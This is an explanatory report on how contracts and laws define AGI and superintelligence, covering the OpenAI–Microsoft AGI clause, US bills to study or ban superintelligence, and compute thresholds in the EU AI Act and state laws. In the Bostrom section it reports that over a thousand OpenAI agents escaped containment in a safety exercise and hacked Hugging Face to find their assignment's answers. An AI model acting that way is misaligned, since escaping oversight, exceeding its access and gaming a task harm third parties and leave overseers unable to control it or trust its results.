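In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. Those profits came to about $100 billion. Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a December 2024 article in The Information that reported these terms, drawing on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

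The test makes more sense given how OpenAI had raised its money. Kahn reported that OpenAI capped its first outside investors' profits at 100 times what they put in, with any excess going to the non-profit, and planned different caps for later investors. Tying AGI to these caps meant that Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early backers everything it had promised them. An investor could sensibly ask for this, but it made the definition of AGI depend on OpenAI's ability to pay investors rather than on how intelligent its systems were.

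The profit figure was much more precise than the Charter's definition, but less precise than it looks. The reported wording refers to the *ability* to generate profits, so OpenAI could have used a forecast to argue that it had met the test, and Microsoft could have responded with a lower forecast. A system as capable as any human could also have failed the test, because it might cost more to run than customers would pay, while a commercially successful product could have passed without being AGI, as in the iPhone example.

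In practice the test favoured Microsoft. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. OpenAI would therefore have struggled to justify declaring AGI early. The same article cites a source who claimed that Microsoft would have access to anything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. If so, the exclusion OpenAI publicly described in 2023 would have had little effect for years. The two companies were reportedly already considering removing the clause.

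### A panel of experts

OpenAI and Microsoft kept the AGI clause for another sixteen months. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a deal that let it reorganise its for-profit business and required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. The deal gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, and extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI.

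Three contract terms still depended on the panel's verdict or on the arrival of AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted until AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. The revenue share was probably worth the most, since The Information later reported that, at 20 per cent, it could have cost OpenAI as much as $135 billion through 2030. If the panel had verified AGI even a year or two early, OpenAI might have saved tens of billions of dollars.

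The panel addressed Microsoft's worry that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely. It did not address Musk's worry that OpenAI would build AGI and keep quiet, because its announced job was to check a declaration OpenAI had already made. The announcement gave nobody else a way to start the process. This mattered less than it had in 2019, since Microsoft would now get the later models anyway.

Outsiders could not tell what evidence would have persuaded the panel. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the companies did not name the panel's members or publish its criteria or its definition of AGI, and Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no shared definition to offer in a joint podcast. Another Decoder article noted that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" a few months earlier. An independent panel can make a decision fairer,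 but it still needs a clear definition of AGI to apply.

The same agreement also included compute thresholds, which were easier to check because engineers could apply them without agreeing on what AGI is. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before OpenAI declared it, the models would be subject to these thresholds, which were set well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models.

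### Dates instead of AGI

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it remained the same, but they still did not publish the definition. They also confirmed that Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and its share of revenue.

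The AGI test had not changed, but the exclusive rights it gave Microsoft were becoming more awkward for OpenAI. According to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026), Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal without taking legal action. OpenAI could end those rights by declaring AGI and convincing the panel, or it could negotiate.

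Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated an amendment to their contract, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause no longer applied, and Field (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*. This is the natural reading, because OpenAI's payments no longer stop if it builds AGI, and nobody has to decide whether it has.

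Both sides gained something. OpenAI could sell its models through other cloud companies, and its payments to Microsoft were capped. The cap is $38 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026), which cites the news site's account of the private terms. This would save OpenAI up to $97 billion compared with the earlier projection of up to $135 billion. Microsoft gave up exclusivity and potentially very large later payments, but a declaration of AGI could no longer cut off the payments that remained, and the companies can settle disputes about the new terms by checking dates and accounts.

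### Brockman's "AGI era"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, just over four months after the amendment. According to Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" and that it would be reasonable to call Astra the first such model. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* adds that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition.

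Reporters asked Brockman whether this was a formal declaration. He replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an exchange from The New Stack that Siegler quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft would have had billions of dollars at stake in the panel disagreeing. Brockman's remark in September 2026 had no such consequences, but OpenAI's separate finding that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity limited who could use the model's strongest hacking skills.

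Brockman also said that AGI had come piece by piece instead of in the one big moment he had once predicted. He may well be right about the technology. If so, AGI might have no specific arrival date, which is a problem for a contract that ends certain rights on that date.

Several researchers rejected the claim. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He also said there would probably never be a single test for AGI, because it is meant to be general.

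Walsh's objection succeeds against a definition of AGI that requires every human ability. It would not have settled a dispute under the 2019 contract, because a system could fail at things a child finds easy and still outperform people at most paid work. Microsoft would have needed evidence about Astra's performance at paid work to show that it was not AGI in the contract's sense.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions themselves. She argued that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the Charter leaves out things like care and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what tasks and with what tools. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI on the public evidence, because no definition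 or measurement is stable enough to judge it against. Strictly, that is a reason to withhold judgement either way, which would have been difficult for a panel whose only job was to say yes or no.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a chipmaker and major partner of OpenAI, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Altman had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said declaring it would have no significance, though he thought it was "sort of" here. Walsh agreed with Altman's description but said the term still mattered to OpenAI, which has to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money and is preparing to sell shares to the public.

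### From one contract to public law

The history gives some support to the view that AGI makes a poor legal trigger. Two companies with excellent lawyers, and more knowledge of the technology than almost anyone, began with a vague definition and then tried a profit threshold. They later gave the decision to an expert panel, and finally agreed on terms that did not depend on whether AGI had been reached. The profit test could be applied using financial records, but it did not measure whether a system was AGI. The panel might have judged that, but by a standard outsiders could not inspect.

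The companies probably had reasons besides vagueness to drop the clause. OpenAI wanted to work with Amazon and needed to give investors a clearer picture of its finances, and it would have wanted lower payments even if everyone had agreed on what AGI was. Since OpenAI never formally declared AGI, the episode provides no evidence of how well a panel or court would have handled a declaration. Experts with a published test and access to the system might have reached a decision that both sides could accept.

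A legislature defining AGI would face different problems. OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their agreement twice in six months because only they had to consent. A safety law protects people who take no part in negotiations, and they would lose that protection if a regulator and a developer quietly dropped an inconvenient trigger. The companies could also keep their definition secret, but the rules against vague statutes would prevent a legislature from doing so.

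Under the contract, OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI, so the companies designed the panel to catch a premature claim. If a statute instead imposed inspections or a ban on any developer that built AGI, the developer would gain by denying it. A panel that waits for the developer's declaration would then be useless, and lawmakers would need to give someone else the power to start an inquiry and enough access to the system to complete it.

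## Can superintelligence be defined well enough to prohibit it?

Two bills introduced in the US Congress define superintelligence. One would have the government study it, and the other would make building it punishable by prison. Both rely on a concept from the 1960s that was not designed for use in court.

### Good's machine and Bostrom's three forms

In a 1965 paper, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

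A ban that used Good's definition would be easy to escape, because it would cover only machines that surpass every person at every intellectual activity. A machine that outdid everyone at mathematics, strategy and engineering but was worse than a good comedian at writing jokes would be legal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* uses a slightly looser definition, which covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

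Bostrom also distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. In his example, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group or individual. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than other animals.

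The distinction matters for law because a test designed for one form can miss another. An examiner who didn't know the thesis had been written in an afternoon would see ordinary human work. The collective form is harder still, since statutes usually regulate "a system". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find answers to their assignment. If a thousand such agents could together outperform any human organisation, although none was exceptional alone, a ban would have to specify whether they count as one system. Weitzel found that OpenAI's definition of AGI leaves the same question open.

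### A call for prohibition

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. It described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

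The phrase "all humans" rules out a comparison with the average person, a possibility that later texts leave open. The conditions for ending the ban are less clear. The Statement does not specify who would measure the consensus, or how researchers could demonstrate that a kind of system was safe before anyone was allowed to build one. Signatories to a short public appeal can reasonably leave these details to legislators, who would have to add them if they copied the text.

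### A definition that nobody has to obey

A bill with a definition of superintelligence already existed by then. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, or S. 2938, that September. Under the bill, an AI is a superintelligence if it has three characteristics, or "can easily be modified" to have them:

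- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods in open-ended environments.
- It can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can "potentially" modify itself in ways that "could plausibly" escape human control.

The second characteristic by itself describes AGI. Requiring all three narrows the definition, but a system of roughly human ability would still meet it if it could work alone for weeks and rewrite its own code to avoid oversight. Bostrom would not have called such a system superintelligence, because it would not be far better than people.

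The low bar does little harm, because companies' duties depend on training compute rather than on the definition of superintelligence. Anyone who trains a system with more than 10^26 operations must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refuses may not release the system and faces fines of at least $1 million a day. The definition only guides the department's research, where words like "potentially" are acceptable. The department must help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence, and must propose options for preventing or managing it, including nationalisation.

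Other definitions in the bill have problems. The definition of AI copies the OECD's phrase "human-defined objectives", so a superintelligence with objectives of its own might fall outside it, even though the bill elsewhere lists the pursuit of unintended goals as a loss of control. Congress could fix this by deleting the phrase. The definition of losing control is very broad, since it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, including a chatbot that replies in English when told to use French.

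The compute trigger has a weakness too, because better algorithms can produce large gains in ability without a matching increase in compute, and some dangerous systems may therefore fall below the line, as described in *Biometric Update*'s article *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The article also quotes Daniel Ho of Stanford, who considers testing before release important but insufficient and wants developers to report problems that appear afterwards.

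The bill also has a gap before release, because it defines deployment as giving people access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore use an untested system internally without breaching the ban on deployment. It would still have to take part in the programme, which would give the government some view of what is happening inside the company.

In a post on its governance site, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed the bill with a few small reservations. The post, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), argues that the bill would give the government an institution to build on and an up-to-date picture of the technology. Any later ban would need that picture, so people who favour a ban have good reason to support the bill even though it doesn't contain one. As of June 2026, the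 bill had two cosponsors and there had been no action on it since it went to committee, according to *S. 2938*, a page on the bill-tracking site LegisLetter.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

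On the day of the announcement, the sponsors used three different thresholds for superintelligence. Sanders wrote on X of "an artificial mind smarter than any human", Axios reported. His office's press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". The one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a much lower threshold, with wording close to that of S. 2938. The description had changed again by the time they introduced the bill.

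| Text | Comparison with humans | Other test | Needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2938, September 2025 | "Match or exceed", most domains or tasks | Long autonomous operation, and self-modification that might escape control | All three | Study |
| Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | "Match or exceed", "a broad range of domains or tasks" | Able to disempower humanity | Either | Ban |
| Sponsors' release, 23 September 2026 | "Exceeds", "most domains" | Able to destroy or disempower humanity | Either | Ban |

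#### "Match or exceed"

The summary's first test would have banned human-level AGI. It might also have covered less capable systems, because a broad range of tasks can be fewer than most tasks. OpenAI released Astra within hours of the summary's publication. If Brockman was right that Astra could count as AGI, it met the summary's definition of superintelligence.

The later description uses "exceeds" instead, according to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. In its account of the bill's text, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) likewise describes a system that beats human performance. This change excludes a system that only equals people, but little else, because the description doesn't specify which people the system must exceed or by how much. If the comparison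 is with the median adult, a system slightly better than that in most fields would legally be a superintelligence, even if any competent specialist could beat it. Comparing it with the best person in each field would set a far higher bar. A criminal statute needs to answer both questions, which Bostrom's "greatly" and the Statement's "all humans" address.

#### "Can easily be modified"

These words, which appear in S. 2938 and the September summary, are meant to stop a developer from building a system that falls just short of the definition, or from switching off an ability before an inspection and restoring it later.

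But it is unclear what counts as easy, and for whom. A modification might take an expert an afternoon and be impossible for everyone else. Astra, for example, reached its near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with a different harness (the software around the model) and no retraining. If that counts as an easy modification, a developer would have to consider every harness that somebody might attach to a model. A drafter could make the phrase more precise, for example by covering only changes that take less than a stated share of the original training compute. The release of 23 September does not mention modification.

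#### The power to disempower humanity

The alternative test covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute" humanity's disempowerment. It has an advantage over a comparison with humans because it describes the danger itself. A system that was mediocre at most things but could design and spread a catastrophic virus might meet this test.

The summary's examples are broader than the test. They include overthrowing "or undermining" the US government. A program that spread false rumours about an election could arguably undermine a government without threatening humanity. The later release drops "undermining".

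The greater problem is proving that a system has the capability, because nobody can test for it by letting the system try. Evaluators could test parts of it, such as hacking or evading shutdown, but they would still have to judge whether those parts added up to the whole capability. Whether a system has the capability also depends on what it is connected to. The same model might be harmless on an isolated computer and dangerous with control of a laboratory, so prosecutors and developers would argue about which setting counts.

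### Banning something before it exists

A law against superintelligence has to work before a superintelligence exists. If a prosecutor needs a finished system to show that it exceeds human ability, the ban has already failed. The sponsors seem aware of this, since their summary has the new department supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". A system that can resist may be difficult to destroy, which is why they want to ban it.

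Legislators can try to stop development earlier by limiting compute, forbidding particular capabilities, punishing those who create unacceptable risks, or letting a regulator decide. The Sanders-Casar bill combines elements of all four approaches.

#### A compute cap

The bill's pause would apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan cites. That is a tenth of the figure in S. 2938. The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules.

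A cap is the only one of these approaches that a developer can apply with confidence before training begins, and it is the easiest to put in a treaty. Sanders compares a deal with China to Ronald Reagan's arms control agreement with Mikhail Gorbachev, in an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Their 1987 treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which inspectors could count without having to judge which weapons were intolerable. Inspectors might similarly be able to check chips and data centres, but not whether a rival's system exceeds human cognition.

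The cap is clear, but it does not define superintelligence. It would stop many large systems that fall far short of superintelligence, which is tolerable in a temporary pause but much harder to defend in a permanent ban. As algorithms improve, a superintelligent system could also be trained below the cap. Because the cap applies only to training, it does not limit how many copies of a model a company runs or how fast they run, which Bostrom's collective and speed forms of superintelligence depend on. To prevent those forms, a cap would also need to cover the computing power used to run models.

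#### A list of forbidden capabilities

The bill also prohibits developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and it counts internal use as deployment. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these characteristics include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, reports that there are six characteristics, including the ability to circumvent restrictions in order to hack computers and, first on the list, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development.

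Evaluators can test for several of these, which would appear well before superintelligence. The magazine Reason objects that they have already appeared. The sponsors say in their press release that current models can hack past restrictions and "automate research to build smarter AI". By the sponsors' account, the leading companies would be breaking the law as soon as it passed. The magazine also points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

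A press release isn't a statute, and a court could decide that a system automates AI research only if it does the whole job. Claude would then fall outside the definition for now, since CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that it leads 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development, under human supervision. "Greatly accelerate" is harder to avoid. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's help with research. Anthropic's own safety policy calls a doubling in the pace of progress, compared with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, "dramatic" acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. The company would find it hard to argue in court that such an acceleration wasn't also great. Cotra's *AI is dramatically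 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while the company has said only that it may do so imminently.

Reason is therefore probably right that the bill would cover some of today's systems. The criterion of being able to deceive humans may cover nearly all of them, since a chatbot that can bluff in a card game meets it.

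The bill's supporters could accept all this and still defend the list. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous capabilities, including AI that develops new AI in place of humans, so he evidently means it to apply to existing technology. If superintelligence could escape control, a law that waited for proof would come too late, and only a law with a wide safety margin would offer protection. Weitzel similarly preferred an overly broad definition of autonomous weapons. Some people in the industry agree about the stakes. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

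This is a serious argument for a broad ban but not for a vague one, because a ban can include a wide safety margin and still define clearly what it covers. The argument also depends on how likely catastrophe is, which experts dispute, and on what benefits would be lost to the margin. Casar hopes for medical breakthroughs from AI, and some of the systems that might produce them could show one of the six characteristics. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for a "more measured approach".

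#### Punishing the risk

An outcome test can be applied before the outcome occurs. Dangerous driving is a crime even when nobody is hurt, and the bill's recklessness standard could work similarly. Prosecutors would try to show that a developer went ahead with a training run knowing it had a substantial chance of producing a system able to disempower humanity.

This fits the danger better than a comparison with human abilities. But juries know roughly what careful driving looks like, and nobody has an equivalent standard for training frontier models. Almost every leading developer would already be reckless if jurors believed Scholz, and none would be if they believed a more optimistic expert. Developers could not predict which expert a jury would believe, so they would have little idea in advance of what they were allowed to do.

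#### A regulator's judgement

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, companies would need a charter from the new department to build or sell advanced AI once the pause ended. They would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. A regulator can consider compute, test results and a company's precautions together, and can revise its judgment as evidence arrives.

Licensing could also solve much of the vagueness problem. Congress could make it a crime to train a large system without a licence, or to continue after an order to stop. A company knows whether it has a licence and whether it has received an order, even if the meaning of superintelligence is unsettled. The definition of superintelligence would then guide the department's decisions but would not have to define a crime. Courts would still need some standard for reviewing a refusal, and a company could complain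 that the department had been too cautious, but a mistaken refusal would delay a product and wouldn't send anyone to prison. The bill goes further, because its ban on superintelligence applies whether or not the department has ruled on a system.

Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have proposed government oversight that does not depend on deciding whether a system is superintelligent. Their paper, as described in InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), recommends placing auditors inside the leading companies. The companies would have to report figures such as the share of research that AI does and the rate of progress, and governments could limit how fast capabilities grow or stop high-stakes experiments. Limiting the growth of capabilities would still require a way to measure it, and METR's estimate shows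 that this is possible for well-specified tasks.

### A narrower ban

Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" for the new Congress that would target only recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds better AI again. This is the process Good described as an intelligence explosion. The bill would avoid comparing machines with people, and it might attract some Republicans.

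Reason notes, however, that the current bill uses the term once and never defines it. According to CityNews, some companies apply it to any use of AI to help improve models, and others only to a fully autonomous process. The first meaning covers work that developers have done for years, such as using one model to write code for the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* is closer to the second, saying that people often use the term for full automation with no human intervention. A company could comply with a ban that used that definition by having one employee review each step, even if the employee approved everything.

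In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, AI policy writer Dean Ball says he expects automated AI research to arrive gradually and mostly out of public view, not in "one recognizably discrete event". He was not writing about the bill, and he favours targeted policy on the subject, but his point raises another obstacle for any ban that takes effect when self-improvement begins, because there may be no single day when it begins. Congress would have to pick a measurable threshold, such as the share of research that AI completes without a person checking it, and give inspectors enough access to measure it. At Anthropic, the share of research that AI completes with only high-level direction rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August, so the leading companies could pass a seemingly distant threshold before Congress votes on it.

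## How do current laws say which AI models are covered?

Enacted AI laws mostly avoid defining AGI or superintelligence. They use proxies to set their scope, mainly training compute, and several also use company revenue to decide which companies have heavier duties. Greg Brockman said in September that GPT-6 Astra could reasonably count as AGI, but this did not change OpenAI's duties under the European Union's AI Act or California's SB 53, because neither law uses AGI to determine which models it covers.

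"Advanced AI" appears in American law but has little legal force. In the opening findings of SB 53, California's legislature warned that advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks. The law's duties, however, apply to "frontier models", which it defines by a numerical threshold.

### The European Union's two tiers

The lower tier of the EU's rules covers general-purpose AI models, which show "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because "significant" is open to dispute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train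 a model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on a large dataset.

A model trained with far more compute than the threshold might still be too narrow to count if it can only transcribe speech, while a very versatile model below the threshold could qualify. The guidelines do not bind the courts, although the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The upper tier covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. A model also enters if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact.

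The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act when it makes that decision. Four of them describe the model: its number of parameters, the size or quality of its training data, its training compute (or the cost, time or energy of training), and the kinds of input and output it handles. The fifth covers its benchmark results, its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use. The last two measure how widely people use it, so a modest model could enter the upper tier partly because it is popular. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

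High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This is the closest the Act comes to a test of general ability. Because it compares models with each other instead of with people, the Commission doesn't need to choose a human benchmark, such as a median adult or a Nobel laureate, as a drafter defining AGI would. But a relative test tracks danger poorly. If one company pulled far ahead, its rivals' models might no longer match the most advanced, even though they would be as dangerous as before.

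A developer can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of crossing 10^25 operations or learning that it will. It may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, either because the model is less advanced than the leading ones or for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. If it rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so even a developer that expects to win has reason to comply in the meantime.

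Under the guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Many developers keep that figure secret. If the company doesn't know it and the original model has systemic risk, the company can use a third of 10^25 floating-point operations as the threshold instead, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

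These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing them with fines. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### One template in three states

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. SB 53 was the first frontier AI safety law in the United States, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

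*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the enacted text in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains a three-step test. First, a model is a foundation model if its developer trained it on broad data, designed it for general output and made it adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Second, a foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who has trained or started to train one is a frontier developer. Third, a frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

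All frontier developers must publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. Only large ones must also publish a safety framework.

The compute test in SB 53 is stricter than the EU's presumption because a developer above 10^26 operations cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is weak or harmless. Regulators also cannot add a model that is below that threshold. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is exempt even if it can help a novice make a biological weapon. The legislature evidently knew this, because it acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need another law.

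The revenue test can be slow to cover a growing company. Suppose a start-up earned $100 million in 2026, then trained a frontier model and earned $2 billion in 2027. It would not become a large developer until January 2028, after a year of selling the model. But the test also counts affiliates' revenue, so a tiny laboratory owned by a supermarket chain would count as a large developer from its first day.

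SB 53 is also less clear than the European guidelines about modified models. It counts the compute for "the original training run" together with any later modifications the developer makes to an existing foundation model. If a small firm lightly modifies a model that someone else trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, one could argue that the firm has trained a frontier model, because the original run counts towards the total. One could also argue that the original developer trained the model and the firm only changed it. The one-third rule gives a clear answer in Europe, but SB 53 has no equivalent.

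New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) originally applied to models that had used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports. The amendment narrowed the group of large developers by defining them by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

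The new text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's figures of 10^26 operations and $500 million. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. It exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI, regardless of what their models can do.

Illinois adopted the same test in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor start a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template. Because the test is the same, developers can do one calculation for all three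 states, but none of the laws covers a dangerous model just below the threshold.

### A classified threshold

The federal government took another approach in Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created the category of "covered frontier model" without a compute or revenue figure. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations, and to set the score at which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

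Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using this arrangement to create a mandatory licence for new models.

This threshold is based on capability in one risk domain, not size, so even a small model could qualify if it is very good at finding flaws in software. But the threshold is very narrow. It would not cover a model that could help make a pandemic virus but was poor at hacking.

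A developer can't check the score itself. In a statute with penalties, a secret threshold would conflict with the principle that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them. But the order doesn't penalize a developer that guesses wrong. Secrecy may have some value, since publishing the test would reveal which hacking skills the NSA worries about most and let developers train models to score just under the threshold.

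### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would apply a version of the states' template nationally. It defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California and uses the same 10^26 figure. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says the bill would stop states from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk, and lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. The bill has not passed and will lapse if Congress does not act before the current session ends in early January 2027.

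The bill differs mainly in how it measures companies. A large frontier developer must have earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "very large" one must have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Companies would have to recalculate these figures every month, so a fast-growing company could start to count as large partway through a calendar year.

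Spending probably predicts how powerful a company's next model will be better than revenue does. A start-up that spends $2 billion on AI over three years and has $300 million in revenue would be large under the bill but not under California's law. Only California's law would classify a software company as large if it had $600 million in annual revenue and trained one frontier model for $400 million.

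But the bill still requires some revenue as well as spending. An independent laboratory that spent $10 billion trying to build superintelligence while selling nothing would stay in the lowest tier under both the bill and the state laws. It would count as a frontier developer once it began a large enough training run, but it would not have to publish a safety framework.

| Law | Training compute | Company size | Other criteria | Status, December 2026 |
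|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10^23, as a guide | None | Significant generality | Applies since August 2025 |
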